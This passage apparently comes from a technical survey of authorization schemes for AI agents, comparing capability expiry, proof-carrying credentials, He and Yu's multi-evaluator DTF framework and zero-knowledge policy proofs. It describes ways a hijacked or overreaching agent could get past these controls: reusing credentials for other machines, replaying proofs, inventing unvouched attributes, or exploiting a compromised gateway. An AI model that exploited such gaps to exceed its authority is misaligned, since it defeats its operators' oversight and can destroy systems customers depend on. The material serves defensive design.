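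Chaudhuri compares two systems. In the ideal system, a single server holds both the policy and the files and checks the policy at every request. In the distributed system, one server issues capabilities and a separate storage server accepts them without seeing the policy. Chaudhuri calls the distributed system safe if nothing can happen in it that couldn't happen in the ideal system, whatever an attacker does. It is secure only if attackers also can't distinguish situations that would look identical to them in the ideal system.

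If the policy never changes, capabilities can replace local checks, but a server that refuses to issue a capability reveals that the requester lacks permission. An attacker could use these refusals to map out the policy without attempting a forbidden operation. Chaudhuri's solution is to give every requester a capability, with those who lack permission getting a fake one that the storage server will reject. Chaudhuri also accepts that some systems needn't worry about this leak. For agents, clear refusals are probably more useful than secrecy, because an agent that receives a fake credential can't tell that its proof needs repair.

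A policy that only ever adds permissions is also safe, since users gain nothing by collecting capabilities early. Removing permissions breaks safety. A user can collect a capability on Monday, lose the permission on Tuesday and still use the capability on Wednesday, when the ideal system would refuse the request.

Giving capabilities an expiry time shortens this gap but doesn't close it. Chaudhuri closes it by also delaying policy changes. The system's clock advances in ticks, every capability expires at the next tick, and policy changes take effect only at a tick. Chaudhuri calls this a "midnight-shift scheme", after the changing of guards at a museum or bank. Suppose ticks come every five minutes, an agent gets a capability at 10:01, and an administrator withdraws the permission at 10:02. Both the permission and the capability end at 10:05, so the capability is never valid without the permission.

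This result gives limited reassurance because Chaudhuri also changes the ideal system to delay policy changes until the next tick. "Safe" now means that nobody exceeds a policy that may be five minutes out of date. An administrator who discovers at 10:02 that an agent has been hijacked cannot revoke its access until 10:05, unless there is a separate way to cancel capabilities. Chaudhuri shows that capabilities can have different lifetimes, provided that any change affecting a capability waits until it has expired. There is good reason to keep a credential's lifetime short, since it is also the longest delay in an emergency.

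Expiry also creates a new leak. When a capability stops working, an attacker can infer that a tick has passed and that any pending changes to the policy have taken effect. Requests in the ideal system have no deadline, so they don't reveal this in the same way. Chaudhuri's main theorem establishes security for changing policies if requests in the ideal system also have deadlines and the server drops any request it hasn't processed in time.

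Because a procap contains conditions, some changes can take effect before it expires. If Alice gives the file to Carol, Bob's procap fails the next time PCFS checks it, because the file's owner is part of the system state. If Alice only regrets giving Bob permission, her certificate and the procap both remain valid until the end of 2009. Whoever writes the policy can therefore decide how quickly a change takes effect, by choosing whether to rely on a fact that an authority signs, which holds until the certificate expires, or one that the system looks up, which can change at any moment.

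### Machine 17 and live traffic

The derivation for machine 17 relied on a statement by Inventory that the machine had no production label and had received no traffic for fourteen days. If Inventory signs this statement at 9:00 and a customer's service starts using the machine at 9:30, the signature is still valid even though the statement is no longer true. To guard against this, the administrator can also require that the machine has no active traffic, and treat this requirement as a condition on the system's state.

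The agent submits its derivation at 10:00. The verifier checks the four signed statements and every step, but not whether machine 17 has active traffic. It issues a credential that allows the agent to terminate the machine if it has no active traffic and the time is between 10:00 and 10:05. The verifier adds this five-minute limit, which is in none of the certificates, as an extra condition on *ctime*. Garg and Pfenning suggest this as a way to keep procaps short-lived.

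At 10:03 a customer's service begins sending requests to machine 17. At 10:04 the agent presents its credential to terminate the machine. The enforcement point queries the monitoring system, finds open connections and refuses. An ordinary five-minute token would have allowed the termination.

But suppose the service pauses thirty seconds later and the agent tries again. The machine now has no active traffic, and Inventory's statement about the past fourteen days still counts even though it is false. The enforcement point would let the agent terminate a machine that had been serving customers moments before.

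In PCFS, state conditions describe only the moment of access, so "no traffic for fourteen days" can't be used directly as one. For rules about the past, Garg and Pfenning require evidence that still exists at the time of access. The monitoring system could record when each machine last had traffic, and the rule could allow termination once fourteen days have passed since then. Their logic supports such arithmetic. For example, one rule in the case study on classified information lets the owner of an unclassified file access it for 90 days after its creation.

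If machine 17 last had traffic at noon on 1 June, the verifier would write two conditions into the credential. The last recorded traffic must still be at noon on 1 June, and *ctime* must be no earlier than noon on 15 June. Any new traffic would change the record and make the credential useless, and it would stay useless after the traffic stopped. If the record updates immediately, the company no longer needs a separate condition on active traffic.

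PCFS can look up a file's owner and label in its own records. A cloud enforcement point would have to get traffic data from a monitoring system, and the data might be a minute old. A customer could also connect after the check but before the machine shuts down. The company could avoid both problems by blocking new connections to the machine, waiting for the traffic record to catch up, and then checking the conditions and terminating the machine. The credential would then also have to authorize blocking connections.

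## Decision records approved by several evaluators

A logical derivation requires someone to write every condition of the policy as a formula. This is easy for conditions on machine 17's label and traffic, but harder for whether another service would fail without the machine, or whether an outage elsewhere makes this a bad time to remove anything. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes having several evaluators vote on such questions. In its Distributed Trust Framework (DTF), trusted software writes up the agent's request as a structured record called a Justification Proof. The evaluators examine the record, and a broker issues a short-lived credential if enough of them approve. Of the schemes for AI agents, DTF is the most explicit that authority should come from an approved record of the decision, regardless of the permissions the agent's account holds.

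### OpenKedge, the system underneath

DTF needs an existing system between agents and the cloud. The prototype runs on OpenKedge, which the same two researchers build and described a month earlier in *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026). An agent connected to OpenKedge can't call the cloud provider directly. It submits an intent proposal, a structured statement of the result it wants. OpenKedge looks up the system's current state, such as which services depend on a machine and how much traffic that machine handles, and checks the proposal against rules written in Cedar. If the rules allow the change, OpenKedge draws up an "execution contract" *C* = (*a*, *R*, *T*), where *a* is the permitted action, *R* the resources and *T* the time limit. It then creates a temporary credential with those limits.

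The first version of OpenKedge governed facts about physical businesses, such as whether a business is open. One of its rules bars an agent from changing a business's status if a person updated it within the past hour and the agent's trust score, a number from 0 to 1 based on its past performance, is below 0.8. An agent with a score of 0.8 or higher may therefore overwrite a change the owner made a minute ago, unless another rule forbids it. When two proposals conflict, OpenKedge ranks them by a weighted sum of the proposer's authority and trust score, ignores proposals that are too old, and escalates ties.

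He and Yu tried OpenKedge in simulated scenarios. In one, an agent proposed to terminate a virtual machine that it believed was unused, and OpenKedge refused because other services depended on it. In another, OpenKedge refused an agent's proposal to shrink a cluster of machines at peak traffic. In a load test with 10,000 concurrent proposals, OpenKedge produced the same contracts, logs and final state each time, and took 11 milliseconds on average to evaluate the policy. The scenarios illustrate how the system works, but the paper doesn't report how many unsafe proposals were tried or how many were stopped.

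OpenKedge leaves each decision to a single policy engine, so one bug or stale fact can get a harmful action approved. DTF keeps the intents, the narrow credentials and the logs, and adds a vote before the broker issues a credential.

### From intent to evidence

A request passes through DTF in seven steps:

1. The agent submits an intent *I*, such as "terminate machine 17", and a gateway rewrites it in a standard form.
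2. A trusted program called the Justification Engine collects the context *C* and the applicable policy *P*, and builds the Justification Proof: *JP* = *f*(*I*, *C*, *P*).
3. Each evaluator *v*ᵢ examines the same *JP* and signs an attestation, *a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ(*JP*). It approves, rejects or abstains, and may add objections or duties.
4. A coordinator applies the voting rule *q* to the list of attestations *A*, using settings Γ that depend on the risk. The decision *D* = *q*(*A*, Γ) is to approve, reject or escalate.
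5. If the decision is to approve, the broker derives the credential, which He and Yu call an Execution Identity: *EI* = *h*(*JP*, *A*, Γ).
6. The broker compares the attempted action *X* with the credential and, if they match, forwards it to the cloud provider, which returns an outcome *O*.
7. An evidence store keeps all these items together as one record.

In DTF, an attestation is one evaluator's signed vote on a decision record. It is unrelated to remote attestation, in which hardware reports what software it is running. Each vote contains that record's hash, so nobody can reuse an approval for a different request.

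The Justification Proof has five fields, *JP* = (*M*, *S*, Π, *R*, *B*). He and Yu use the termination of a virtual machine as their own example, which carries over easily to machine 17:

| Field | Content | Entry for machine 17 |
|---|---|---|
| *M*, the mutation | The exact change proposed | Terminate machine 17 |
| *S*, the state | The facts relied on at the time of the decision | Owner, traffic, protection labels, dependent services, current incidents |
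| Π, the policy basis | The policies applied, with their versions | The company's rules on destructive actions |
| *R*, the risk assessment | The level of risk and how strong the approval must be | High, because termination is permanent |
| *B*, the boundary | The most that a credential may allow | Terminate machine 17 only, within five minutes, after checking again that it has no active traffic |

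The record doesn't include the agent's reasoning. The engine gathers the facts itself from the company's inventory, its incident reports and a map of dependencies between services, typically in under 20 milliseconds. The agent therefore can't leave out facts that count against it, as it could in proof-carrying authorization, though it still chooses what to propose.

### The voting rule

He and Yu want several evaluators because different checks fail in different ways. A policy evaluator can apply the written rule correctly but use an outdated map of dependencies. A simulator can predict the usual effects of a termination but fail to account for a rule that protects this machine. A human reviewer can understand why the change makes sense but miss a malformed field in the record. The prototype has seven evaluators in five classes. Two check policy, two check dependencies and current state,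 one assesses risk, one simulates the effects, and one refers the record to a person.

Let *A*⁺ be the set of evaluators that approve and *A*⁻ the set that reject. The settings Γ fix a quorum *k*, a rejection threshold *r* and the evaluators that hold a veto. The rule *q* then gives one of three decisions:

- Reject, if an evaluator with a veto rejects or if |*A*⁻| ≥ *r*.
- Approve, if neither condition for rejection holds and |*A*⁺| ≥ *k*.
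- Escalate, for instance to a human reviewer, in every other case.

In the prototype, a low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three. For protected resources, the dependency evaluators and the human reviewer also have vetoes. He and Yu don't give the prototype's value of *r*. If a company set it to 2, votes on a high-risk termination would come out like this:

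| Votes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Five approve, one without a veto rejects, one abstains | Approve |
| Five approve, two reject | Reject |
| Three approve, four abstain | Escalate, because the quorum is four |
| Both policy and both dependency evaluators approve, three abstain | Escalate, because only two classes approve |
| Six approve, one dependency evaluator rejects, and the machine is protected | Reject, because of the veto |

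The published formula for *q* leaves out the requirement about classes, so by itself it would approve the request in the fourth row. It also checks only whether an evaluator with a veto has rejected, so if that evaluator crashes before it votes, the others can approve a request without it. The prototype's coordinator prevents this by escalating when a required class is missing.

In an emergency such as an outage, an engineer may need a change approved by fewer evaluators than usual. DTF allows this if the policy provides for it, but still requires the decision record, the narrow credential and a review afterward. Emergency credentials in the prototype typically last 120 seconds, compared with 300 for ordinary destructive actions.

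### Keeping the credential within the boundary

The boundary has four parts, *B* = (μ, ρ, τ, Ω), for the action, the resources, the time and the duties. The broker may issue a credential only if

Scope(*EI*) ⪯ *B*,

where ⪯ means "no broader than" in all four parts. If the boundary allows five minutes, a credential for two minutes satisfies the condition and one for ten minutes does not. A credential that also covers machine 18 fails, and so does one that omits the duty to check the traffic again. The broker may shorten the time or add a check on its own initiative, but it may not widen anything.

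When the agent uses the credential, the broker applies a separate test, Valid(*EI*, *X*) = 1, to check that the credential permits the call the agent actually makes. Both this validity test and the scope condition, which compares the credential with the approval, are necessary. Suppose a bug in the broker turned "machine 17" into a pattern that matches every machine. The agent's call to terminate machine 18 would then pass the validity test because the faulty credential permits it, and only the scope condition would reveal the mistake.

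Some cloud platforms can't express such fine limits. In that case, He and Yu require the broker either to check calls itself or to refuse to issue a credential. Their prototype issues temporary credentials from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

The duties in Ω resemble the conditions in a PCFS procap, except that the PCFS verifier adds conditions on the current state automatically. In DTF, a fact in the field *S* is a snapshot, and the broker checks it again only if the boundary includes a duty to do so. If the record for machine 17 contains a duty to check traffic but none to check ownership, and the machine passes to another team two minutes after the vote, the credential still works. The policy writer therefore has to anticipate which facts might change.

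### Whether a Justification Proof is a proof

A Justification Proof is more accurately called a decision record. It lists facts, cites policies and proposes a boundary, but its steps don't follow from one another by fixed rules, unlike those in the derivation for machine 17. Two competent evaluators can read it and disagree. If two checkers disagreed about a derivation, at least one of them would have a bug. He and Yu write that "a proof alone is a claim", which becomes an authorization decision only through the vote. They leave "typed proof languages", which could make the record more like a formal proof, to future work.

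A derivation requires less trust than a DTF decision record, because a small program can check it. Relying on a DTF record means trusting the engine that builds it, the evaluators, the coordinator, the broker and the evidence store. The prototype's modules come to 3,950 lines, not counting the test software and, apparently, the evaluators, and they rely on several databases and cloud services. An auditor can't recheck an evaluator's risk assessment as she could a derivation, so she has to take it largely on trust.

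A decision record can include evidence that nobody has turned into a rule, such as a simulator's forecast or an engineer's doubts, and that evidence can count against a request. In proof-carrying authorization, an engineer who thinks a termination unwise can prevent it only by withholding a signature that the policy requires. If the derivation succeeds without her, it does not record her objection. DTF keeps all the votes, including overruled objections, so a later reviewer can tell a contested approval from a unanimous one.

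The two forms can be combined. An administrator could sign a rule that the agent may terminate a machine if four evaluators from three classes sign approvals of the record with a given hash. The agent could then derive its permission using the signed votes as premises. Anyone could check that the votes were sufficient, but they would still have to trust the evaluators' judgments, as they trust Inventory's statement that machine 17 is unused. An agent assembling its own proof could leave out a rejection, so the veto rule would have to require a signed statement from each veto holder that it does not object.

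He and Yu do argue for some general properties of DTF, under four assumptions:

- A1: The system that carries out actions enforces the limits in each credential.
- A2: Nobody can silently change or delete evidence.
- A3: The voting rule approves only when its configured requirements are met.
- A4: The stored record and context correspond to the action attempted.

These assumptions imply that every high-stakes action that passes through DTF has an approved record, stays within its boundary, and leaves evidence that an auditor can use to re-examine the decision. This result is much weaker than Garg and Pfenning's theorem about procaps, which rules out a failure that splitting one check into two could plausibly have caused. DTF's properties mostly restate its assumptions. For example, A1 is that the system enforces the limits, and the corresponding property is that actions stay within them.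 The list of assumptions is useful as a specification of what a company would have to build.

### Replaying a decision

For each request, the evidence store keeps the record

*EC* = (*I*, *C*, *P*, *JP*, *A*, Γ, *D*, *EI*, *X*, *O*).

If machine 17 turns out to have been important, an auditor can see from this record what the agent proposed, which facts and which version of the policy the evaluators had, how each of them voted, what the credential allowed and what happened. She can then replay the decision by applying the policy to the recorded facts again, checking the signatures and recounting the votes. Replay can reveal that the engine recorded no dependent services when there were three, so the evaluators approved a reasonable request based on false information. DTF also keeps records of refused requests, which helps a company notice an agent that keeps making them.

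Replay works best for evaluators that always give the same answer to the same input. The auditor can rerun a policy check, but she can only verify the signature on a person's approval and read any comments. To rerun a check, she may also need a saved snapshot of the context, because the prototype's record contains only a hash of it. She can use the hash to confirm that a snapshot is the one the engine used, but she can't recover the context from the hash if nobody saved a snapshot.

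Storing such records costs little compared with their value. Half of the prototype's records are no larger than 11.2 kilobytes, so a million typical ones would take up about 11 gigabytes. A greater obstacle is that the records contain maps of the company's systems and details of its weak points, which the company may not want to show to outsiders. *AID-Guard* (2026), another design for authorizing agents' actions, addresses this with two kinds of audit. Anyone can check the signatures and confirm that no part of the record is missing, without seeing the sensitive contents. Only auditors with special access can open those contents and rerun the policy decision, so the public has to rely on them to learn whether the decision followed from the facts.

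### Results on synthetic requests

He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests, in 50 runs of 200 each, in a simulated cloud. The requests covered terminations, configuration changes during partial outages, and emergency actions. Of these, 7,600 were admissible and 2,400 unsafe. The unsafe ones fell into five groups:

- 900 lacked information about dependencies.
- 650 relied on stale facts.
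- 350 targeted protected resources.
- 300 tried to use an approved credential for a different action or resource, or after it had expired, which the paper calls boundary drift.
- 200 came with malformed output from an evaluator.

The same requests went to two simpler systems. One gave the agent standing access and kept ordinary audit logs. The other checked each request against the policy first but still carried it out with standing access.

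| Result | DTF | Policy check with standing access | Standing access alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests blocked or escalated | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Boundary drift refused | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average resources exposed per approval | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Complete evidence | 100% | 64.6% | 41.8% |
| Decisions successfully replayed | 99.9% | 58.7% | 23.0% |

A decision took 58.3 milliseconds on average: 18.5 to build the record, 24.3 for the evaluators to assess it, 3.1 to count the votes, and 12.4 to issue the credential. 99% of decisions took 171.3 milliseconds or less. No person can review a record in that time, so these figures describe decisions made by software alone. Such delays would hardly matter to an agent that terminates a few machines an hour.

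He and Yu also removed parts of DTF one at a time. With a single evaluator in place of the vote, 61 of the 200 malformed cases would have gone ahead. Without the narrow credential, all 300 drift attempts could be executed, because the agent again used standing access. Without the combined evidence record, auditors had to piece decisions together from separate logs and could replay only 52.1% of them.

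### How much the results show

Several of these results were certain before the test began. The broker issues a credential for one resource, so the average exposure is one. Standing access alone includes no further check on a request that its permissions cover. Complete evidence must include information that only DTF produces, such as evaluators' votes. He and Yu acknowledge that a score of 100% means only that the prototype enforced its intended rules under controlled conditions. This is useful to know, since software often fails to do what its designers intended, but it doesn't show how often DTF would stop a harmful action in practice.

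The unsafe requests were also the kinds that the rules were designed to catch. The test included cases of missing information, malformed votes and protected resources, and DTF escalates when a required class of evaluator is missing, rejects malformed votes and allows vetoes over protected resources. Harder cases would include a policy with a gap in it, or an inventory that presents wrong information as certain and misleads all the evaluators at once. The two researchers wrote the rules, generated the requests and chose the competing systems, and they also build the underlying product. That isn't necessarily improper, but an outsider would probably have picked cases less favourable to DTF.

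The paper also doesn't report how many of the 7,600 admissible requests DTF approved. A system that refused or escalated every request would also stop 100% of the unsafe ones. He and Yu write that DTF "successfully processed" all 2,000 emergency requests, which suggests that it didn't do this, but doesn't show how often it refused requests by mistake. If DTF sent a tenth of ordinary requests to a person, a company would notice that much more than the 58 milliseconds.

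The most serious gap is that no system in the test combined a single policy check with a narrow credential. DTF differs from the policy check in having a vote and in having a narrow credential, so the comparison can't separate the benefits of the two.

The figures for the policy check make this worse because they are hard to reconcile. The check let through 336 of the 2,400 unsafe requests, which He and Yu attribute to stale facts or missing information about dependencies. But it also refused none of the 300 drift attempts, which are among those 2,400 requests. If the 336 include the drift attempts, only 36 requests got through for other reasons, and a narrow credential would have raised the policy check's score from 86% to 98.5% without any vote. If the 336 don't include them, 636 unsafe requests got through and the score should be 73.5%, which a narrow credential would have raised to 86%.

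Even the requests that got through because of poor information may not be evidence for voting. DTF's engine gathers fresh facts about dependencies before the evaluators vote, and a single policy engine with the same facts might have refused the same requests. The experiment with a single evaluator shows that one evaluator is a weak safeguard when its output is malformed, but it doesn't settle whether voting helps, because rejecting malformed output might have stopped many of the 61 cases.

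*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, comes close to testing the missing combination. It describes a version of OpenKedge with short-lived, narrow credentials and no vote. This version checks each request against the policy and then checks whether the agent's stated reason fits the facts. For example, the second check fails if an agent wants to terminate a machine because of high processor use but monitoring shows a load of 15%. In a test with 2,500 unsafe requests, the policy check stopped 2,325 and the check on reasons stopped the other 175. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 52.6 for DTF.

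The two tests did not demonstrate that voting adds any benefit over two automatic checks and a narrow credential, but they used different synthetic requests, so they don't prove that voting is useless. Voting is reasonable because independent evaluators can catch one another's mistakes, and the argument is strongest for permanent actions where a few extra milliseconds don't matter. However, evaluators that share a blind spot will approve the same mistake, and these tests did not measure how independent the seven evaluators were.

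### Evidence in a discontinued database

According to He and Yu, the prototype stores its evidence in Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), a service designed to make changes to records detectable. A hash linked each block of records to the one before, so an altered record would no longer match the hashes that came after it. But AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* gives 31 July 2025 as the date QLDB shut down completely, about ten months before the paper appeared in May 2026. AWS had given notice on 18 July 2024, in an announcement that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, and existing customers could use the service until the shutdown.

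The evaluation may have taken place before that date, but the paper doesn't date its runs, and it describes the prototype in the present tense as a deployed system. If the runs took place later, the description of the storage is wrong. Either way, nobody can now build or retest the prototype as described. This most directly affects the results on evidence and replay, which deserve little weight until somebody reproduces them with a different store.

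The design doesn't depend on QLDB, since DTF requires only that changes to the evidence be detectable, but replacing QLDB takes some work. AWS's *Replace Amazon QLDB with Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL for audit use cases* explains that the suggested substitute, an ordinary relational database, keeps no permanent, immutable record of changes. Customers have to generate the history themselves and store it elsewhere. Users with the right permissions can alter tables of past changes, so AWS recommends keeping those tables in a separate, secured database. Assumption A2 would then depend on who holds which permissions, unless the customer also links the records by hashes in its own software. The original OpenKedge, by He and Yu, linked its records this way and kept them in ordinary AWS logs and a relational database.

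### A later design without a vote

In October 2026 the two researchers published another design, *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), in which monitoring systems, human reviewers or AI models supply statements, each trusted only on particular matters. The policy determines which statements a request needs. The system asks for any that are missing and refuses a request that violates a requirement. *KedgeFlow* describes no vote among evaluators. Its design is closer to the derivation for machine 17, where Roster's statement counted only on the question of who was on call.

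The claims are narrower too, and the code and raw logs are public. The software passed all 58 of its tests, which included altered requests, attempts to use one permission twice, and lost responses. The tests ran on a single computer against a simulated target. In one test, He and Yu deliberately wrote a policy that was too permissive, and the system took down a server that should have stayed up, although the permission was valid and every check had passed. The component that would evaluate the evidence and decide on requests doesn't exist yet, so a short test script stood in for it.

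## Zero-knowledge proofs that a policy is satisfied

Anyone who checks a derivation or a decision record has to read the facts in it, which is a problem when the verifier doesn't belong to the company that owns those facts. For example, if an outside firm hosts machine 17 and runs the verifier, and the policy forbids terminating a machine that serves a regulated customer, the agent would have to show the firm which customers use the machine. Tokens don't solve this. *Authorization Without Disclosure* notes that even when a server receives a token it can't read, some other component must evaluate the underlying claims in the clear.

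With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent could show that the condition holds without revealing the customers. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives the three standard requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover has a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero-knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

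### Proving knowledge of a secret

The simplest such proof shows that the prover knows a secret number. Gopalakrishna works through a small example of a method by Claus Schnorr. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, except in exponents, which use remainders after division by 11 because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The prover's secret is *x* = 7, and everyone knows *y* = 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23.

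1. The prover picks a random number *w* = 3 and sends *a* = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, *e* = 5.
3. The prover sends *z* = *w* + *ex* = 3 + 35 = 38, which leaves 5.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ = *a* · *y*ᵉ. Both sides come to 9, so it accepts.

A cheat who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one challenge. If she expects *e* = 2, she can choose *z* = 4 and work backward to *a* = 2, which passes the check. She can't answer any other challenge. In this example she would guess right one time in eleven, but real systems use numbers so large that a guess is almost certain to fail.

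The verifier learns nothing about the secret *x* from a genuine exchange, because anyone who doesn't know *x* can use the cheat's trick to make up an exchange that looks just like a genuine one. One example is *a* = 2, *e* = 2, *z* = 4.

An agent can produce the whole proof by itself if it computes the challenge by hashing the statement, the details of the request and *a*. It can't predict the hash, so it can't choose *a* to suit the challenge. Like a signature, the finished proof is valid only for that request.

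To prove that a policy is satisfied, somebody first has to turn the policy into equations. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a translation in which an expression equals zero if a condition is true and is positive if it is false. "The owner is the agent's team" becomes (*owner* − *team*)². "And" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. If *r* is the number of regulated customers on a machine, the rule that the agent's team must own the machine and no regulated customer may use it becomes

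(*owner* − *team*)² + *r*² = 0.

With two regulated customers, the left side is at least 4 and the rule fails. The agent proves that it knows values that make the equation true, without revealing them. Working systems encode policies in various ways, but all produce a set of equations, called constraints, that together make up a circuit.

### Four conditions for authorization

In September 2026, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, set out what such a proof would have to establish to count as authorization. They define a relation, *R*_CVA(*x*, *w*), between a public statement *x*, which a gateway sees, and a private witness *w*, which only the agent knows:

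*x* = (*id*, *h*_q, *h*_c, *pid*, *n*, *t*)

*w* = (*sk*, *ρ*, *attrs*, *q*, *c*)

The witness contains the agent's secret key *sk*, a random number *ρ*, its private attributes *attrs*, the full request *q* and the full context *c*. The statement contains the agent's public identity *id*, hashes of the request and the context, an identifier *pid* for one version of the policy, a number *n* for single use, and a time *t*. The relation holds if four conditions are all true:

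| Condition | Formula | Misuse if it is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Commit(*sk*, *ρ*) = *id* | Another agent copies the proof and uses it under its own identity |
| Request | Hash(*q*) = *h*_q | An agent proves that it may terminate machine 17 and uses the proof to terminate machine 18 |
| Context | Hash(*c*) = *h*_c | An agent makes a proof for the staging environment and uses it in production |
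| Policy | *P*(*attrs*, *q*, *c*) = 1 | Any agent with a key can get any request approved, because the proof shows only who is asking for what |

The function Commit fixes the agent's secret without revealing it, and *P* is the policy, which returns 1 if it permits the request. Since *pid* is a hash of the policy's code and version number, an agent can't use a proof made under an older, looser version of the policy to satisfy the current one.

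The relation has a serious gap because none of the four conditions requires anyone to vouch for the attributes. If the policy demands clearance level 3, an agent can put "clearance 3" in its witness and produce a valid proof. Secrecy makes this worse, since nobody else sees the invented value. The derivation for machine 17 prevented this by requiring Inventory and Roster to sign their own statements. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández could have *P* check an authority's signature on the attributes, but their definition doesn't require it.

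The request is also less private than the formulas suggest. A broker can't write a credential for terminating machine 17 without knowing the request, so it has to see *q* and compute the hash itself. Outsiders see only *h*_q, but because the hash input includes no random number, someone who suspects a termination can hash the request for each machine until one matches.

### Why the gateway must remember nonces

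Checking a proof is a fixed calculation, so a proof that passes once will pass every time. Reusing a proof to terminate machine 17 again does little extra harm, but reusing one to pay an invoice again is harmful. The proof can't record whether anyone has already used it, because that changes after the agent makes the proof.

The gateway therefore keeps a list *N* of every nonce it has accepted, where a nonce is a number meant to be used once. It accepts a request only if

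VerifyAuth(*x*, *π*) = 1, *n* is not in *N*, and *t*_min ≤ *t* ≤ *t*_max,

where *π* is the proof and the last condition sets a time window. It then adds *n* to the list. The nonce and the time have to be part of the statement that the proof covers, or an attacker could attach a fresh nonce to an old proof. The time window also keeps the list short, since the gateway can delete a nonce once its time has passed. A company with several gateways would need them to share one list. Otherwise an agent could use the same proof once at each.

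In Gopalakrishna's system, the gateway also chooses the nonces. An agent normally can't stockpile proofs, because it doesn't know which nonce it will receive.

### The prototype

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype with Groth16, a widely used proof system that produces very short proofs. Its circuit has 531 constraints. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, making a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds and verifying one took 309, and each proof was 805 bytes. Preparing the private values took another 62 milliseconds. These times include starting a new Node.js process for each command, so they are a poor measure of the cryptography's speed. A gateway that kept the software running would probably be much faster.

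The prototype implements only part of the relation. Its public statement is (*id*, *h*_plan, *n*, *t*), where *h*_plan is a hash of the agent's whole plan. The most important omission is the context, *h*_c, without which nothing in the statement ties a proof to the environment or system state in which the agent made it.

The statement also has no explicit policy version. The circuit fixes the policy, and a Groth16 verification key works for only one circuit, so a gateway with one key in effect enforces one policy. But if the gateway temporarily keeps the old key after a policy change, an agent can choose the looser policy, and an auditor can't tell from the statement which policy applied. The prototype doesn't handle delegation between agents, and it can't guarantee that an agent carries out the plan it committed to. The gateway returns only "permit" or "deny", so a company would still need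 a broker to issue the credential.

The circuit also seems too small to compute the plan's hash. The paper lists SHA-256(*plan*) = *h*_plan among the conditions that the proof establishes, but computing SHA-256, a standard hash function, inside a circuit normally takes tens of thousands of constraints. The prototype's circuit has only 531, so the prototype must compute the hash elsewhere. The proof may then be tied to a particular hash without showing that the plan behind it is the one that satisfied the policy. An honest gateway that sees the plan could recompute the hash and compare the details, but that check would not be part of the proof. Nobody has independently audited the circuit.

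### If an attacker controls the gateway

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández claim that the ties to principal, request and policy "are not weakened by gateway compromise". They concede that an attacker who controls the gateway could disable the replay check, which uses the gateway's stored list, but argue that the other guarantees depend on mathematics.

The claim is true of the proofs themselves, since an attacker who has compromised the gateway can't turn a proof about machine 17 into a valid proof about machine 18. But the attacker doesn't need a valid proof, because in the paper's workflow the gateway both checks the proof and issues the decision. The attacker can make the gateway skip the check and answer "permit", or replace the verification key with a different one. Elsewhere, the paper more accurately lists the gateway as partially trusted and places its compromise outside the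 threat model.

If the company stores each statement and proof where the gateway can't alter them, an auditor with the right verification key can still find the approvals that had no valid proof, but only after machine 18 has been terminated. To prevent the termination, some component beyond the gateway has to check the proof.

In *Prezta* (Wei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026), the protected device checks the proof itself. The devices are industrial equipment, such as relays in electrical substations, that lack the computing power to evaluate a complicated policy and usually depend on a gateway to do it. *Prezta* runs the policy on the user's computer in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which executes an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The device stores an identifier of the approved program, signed by the policy authority, and checks the proof against it,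 so there is no gateway for an attacker to compromise.

The program also checks an identity provider's signature on the user's attributes, which fills the gap in *R*_CVA. The device still has to compare the public inputs with what it can observe. Otherwise a user could produce a valid proof that access is permitted at noon and present it at midnight. *Prezta* uses zero-knowledge proofs because they are sound and quick to check, not to hide anything.

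In the cloud, a broker would still have to exchange the proof for a token, so there would again be a component that can issue a token without a proof.

### Richer policies

*Prezta* supports much more varied policies than the prototype. Wei and colleagues wrote a compiler for XACML, a standard policy language, and it handled 323 of the 389 usable cases in a public test suite, all correctly. Generating proofs is slow, however, and most took about 14 or 28 seconds on a 16-processor cloud machine. The times fall into two clusters because the zkVM rounds the length of each run up to a power of two. Checking a proof took about 15 milliseconds.

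Wei and colleagues' optimizations cut the proof time for one policy from 1,302 seconds to 27. Much of the remaining time is spent checking the identity provider's signature. Without that check, 88.6% of the policies took about 7 seconds, so faster signature checks would help a lot. Half a minute is tolerable before a permanent action such as a termination, but any fact in the proof about live traffic would be half a minute old when the proof arrived.

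Gopalakrishna's system is much faster because it proves much simpler statements. In the main example, a trading agent shows that a client's order of $7.35 million is within a $10 million limit, without revealing the amount. The agent publishes a commitment to the amount *v*, which hides *v* and prevents the agent from changing it later. The verifier can use this commitment to compute a commitment to 10 million − *v* without learning *v*. The agent then proves that both hidden numbers are non-negative and below a fixed maximum. If the order were over the limit, the second number would be negative and the proof would fail.

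This scheme uses Bulletproofs, a proof system designed to show that a number lies within a range. One range proof for a 32-bit number takes 6.2 milliseconds to generate and 1.0 millisecond to verify. Each proof also covers the nonce, the order and the policy version. The Groth16 prototype lacks an explicit policy version. A governance team signs the rules so that a hijacked agent can't write its own rule with a limit it can meet.

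The three systems proved different policies on different computers, so their times are only a rough guide:

| | Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | Gopalakrishna | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | One small circuit | A range check on one 32-bit number | 323 XACML test cases |
| Proof system | Groth16 | Bulletproofs | RISC Zero zkVM |
| Time to prove | 352 ms, with start-up | 6.2 ms | About 14 or 28 s |
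| Time to verify | 309 ms, with start-up | 1.0 ms | About 15 ms |
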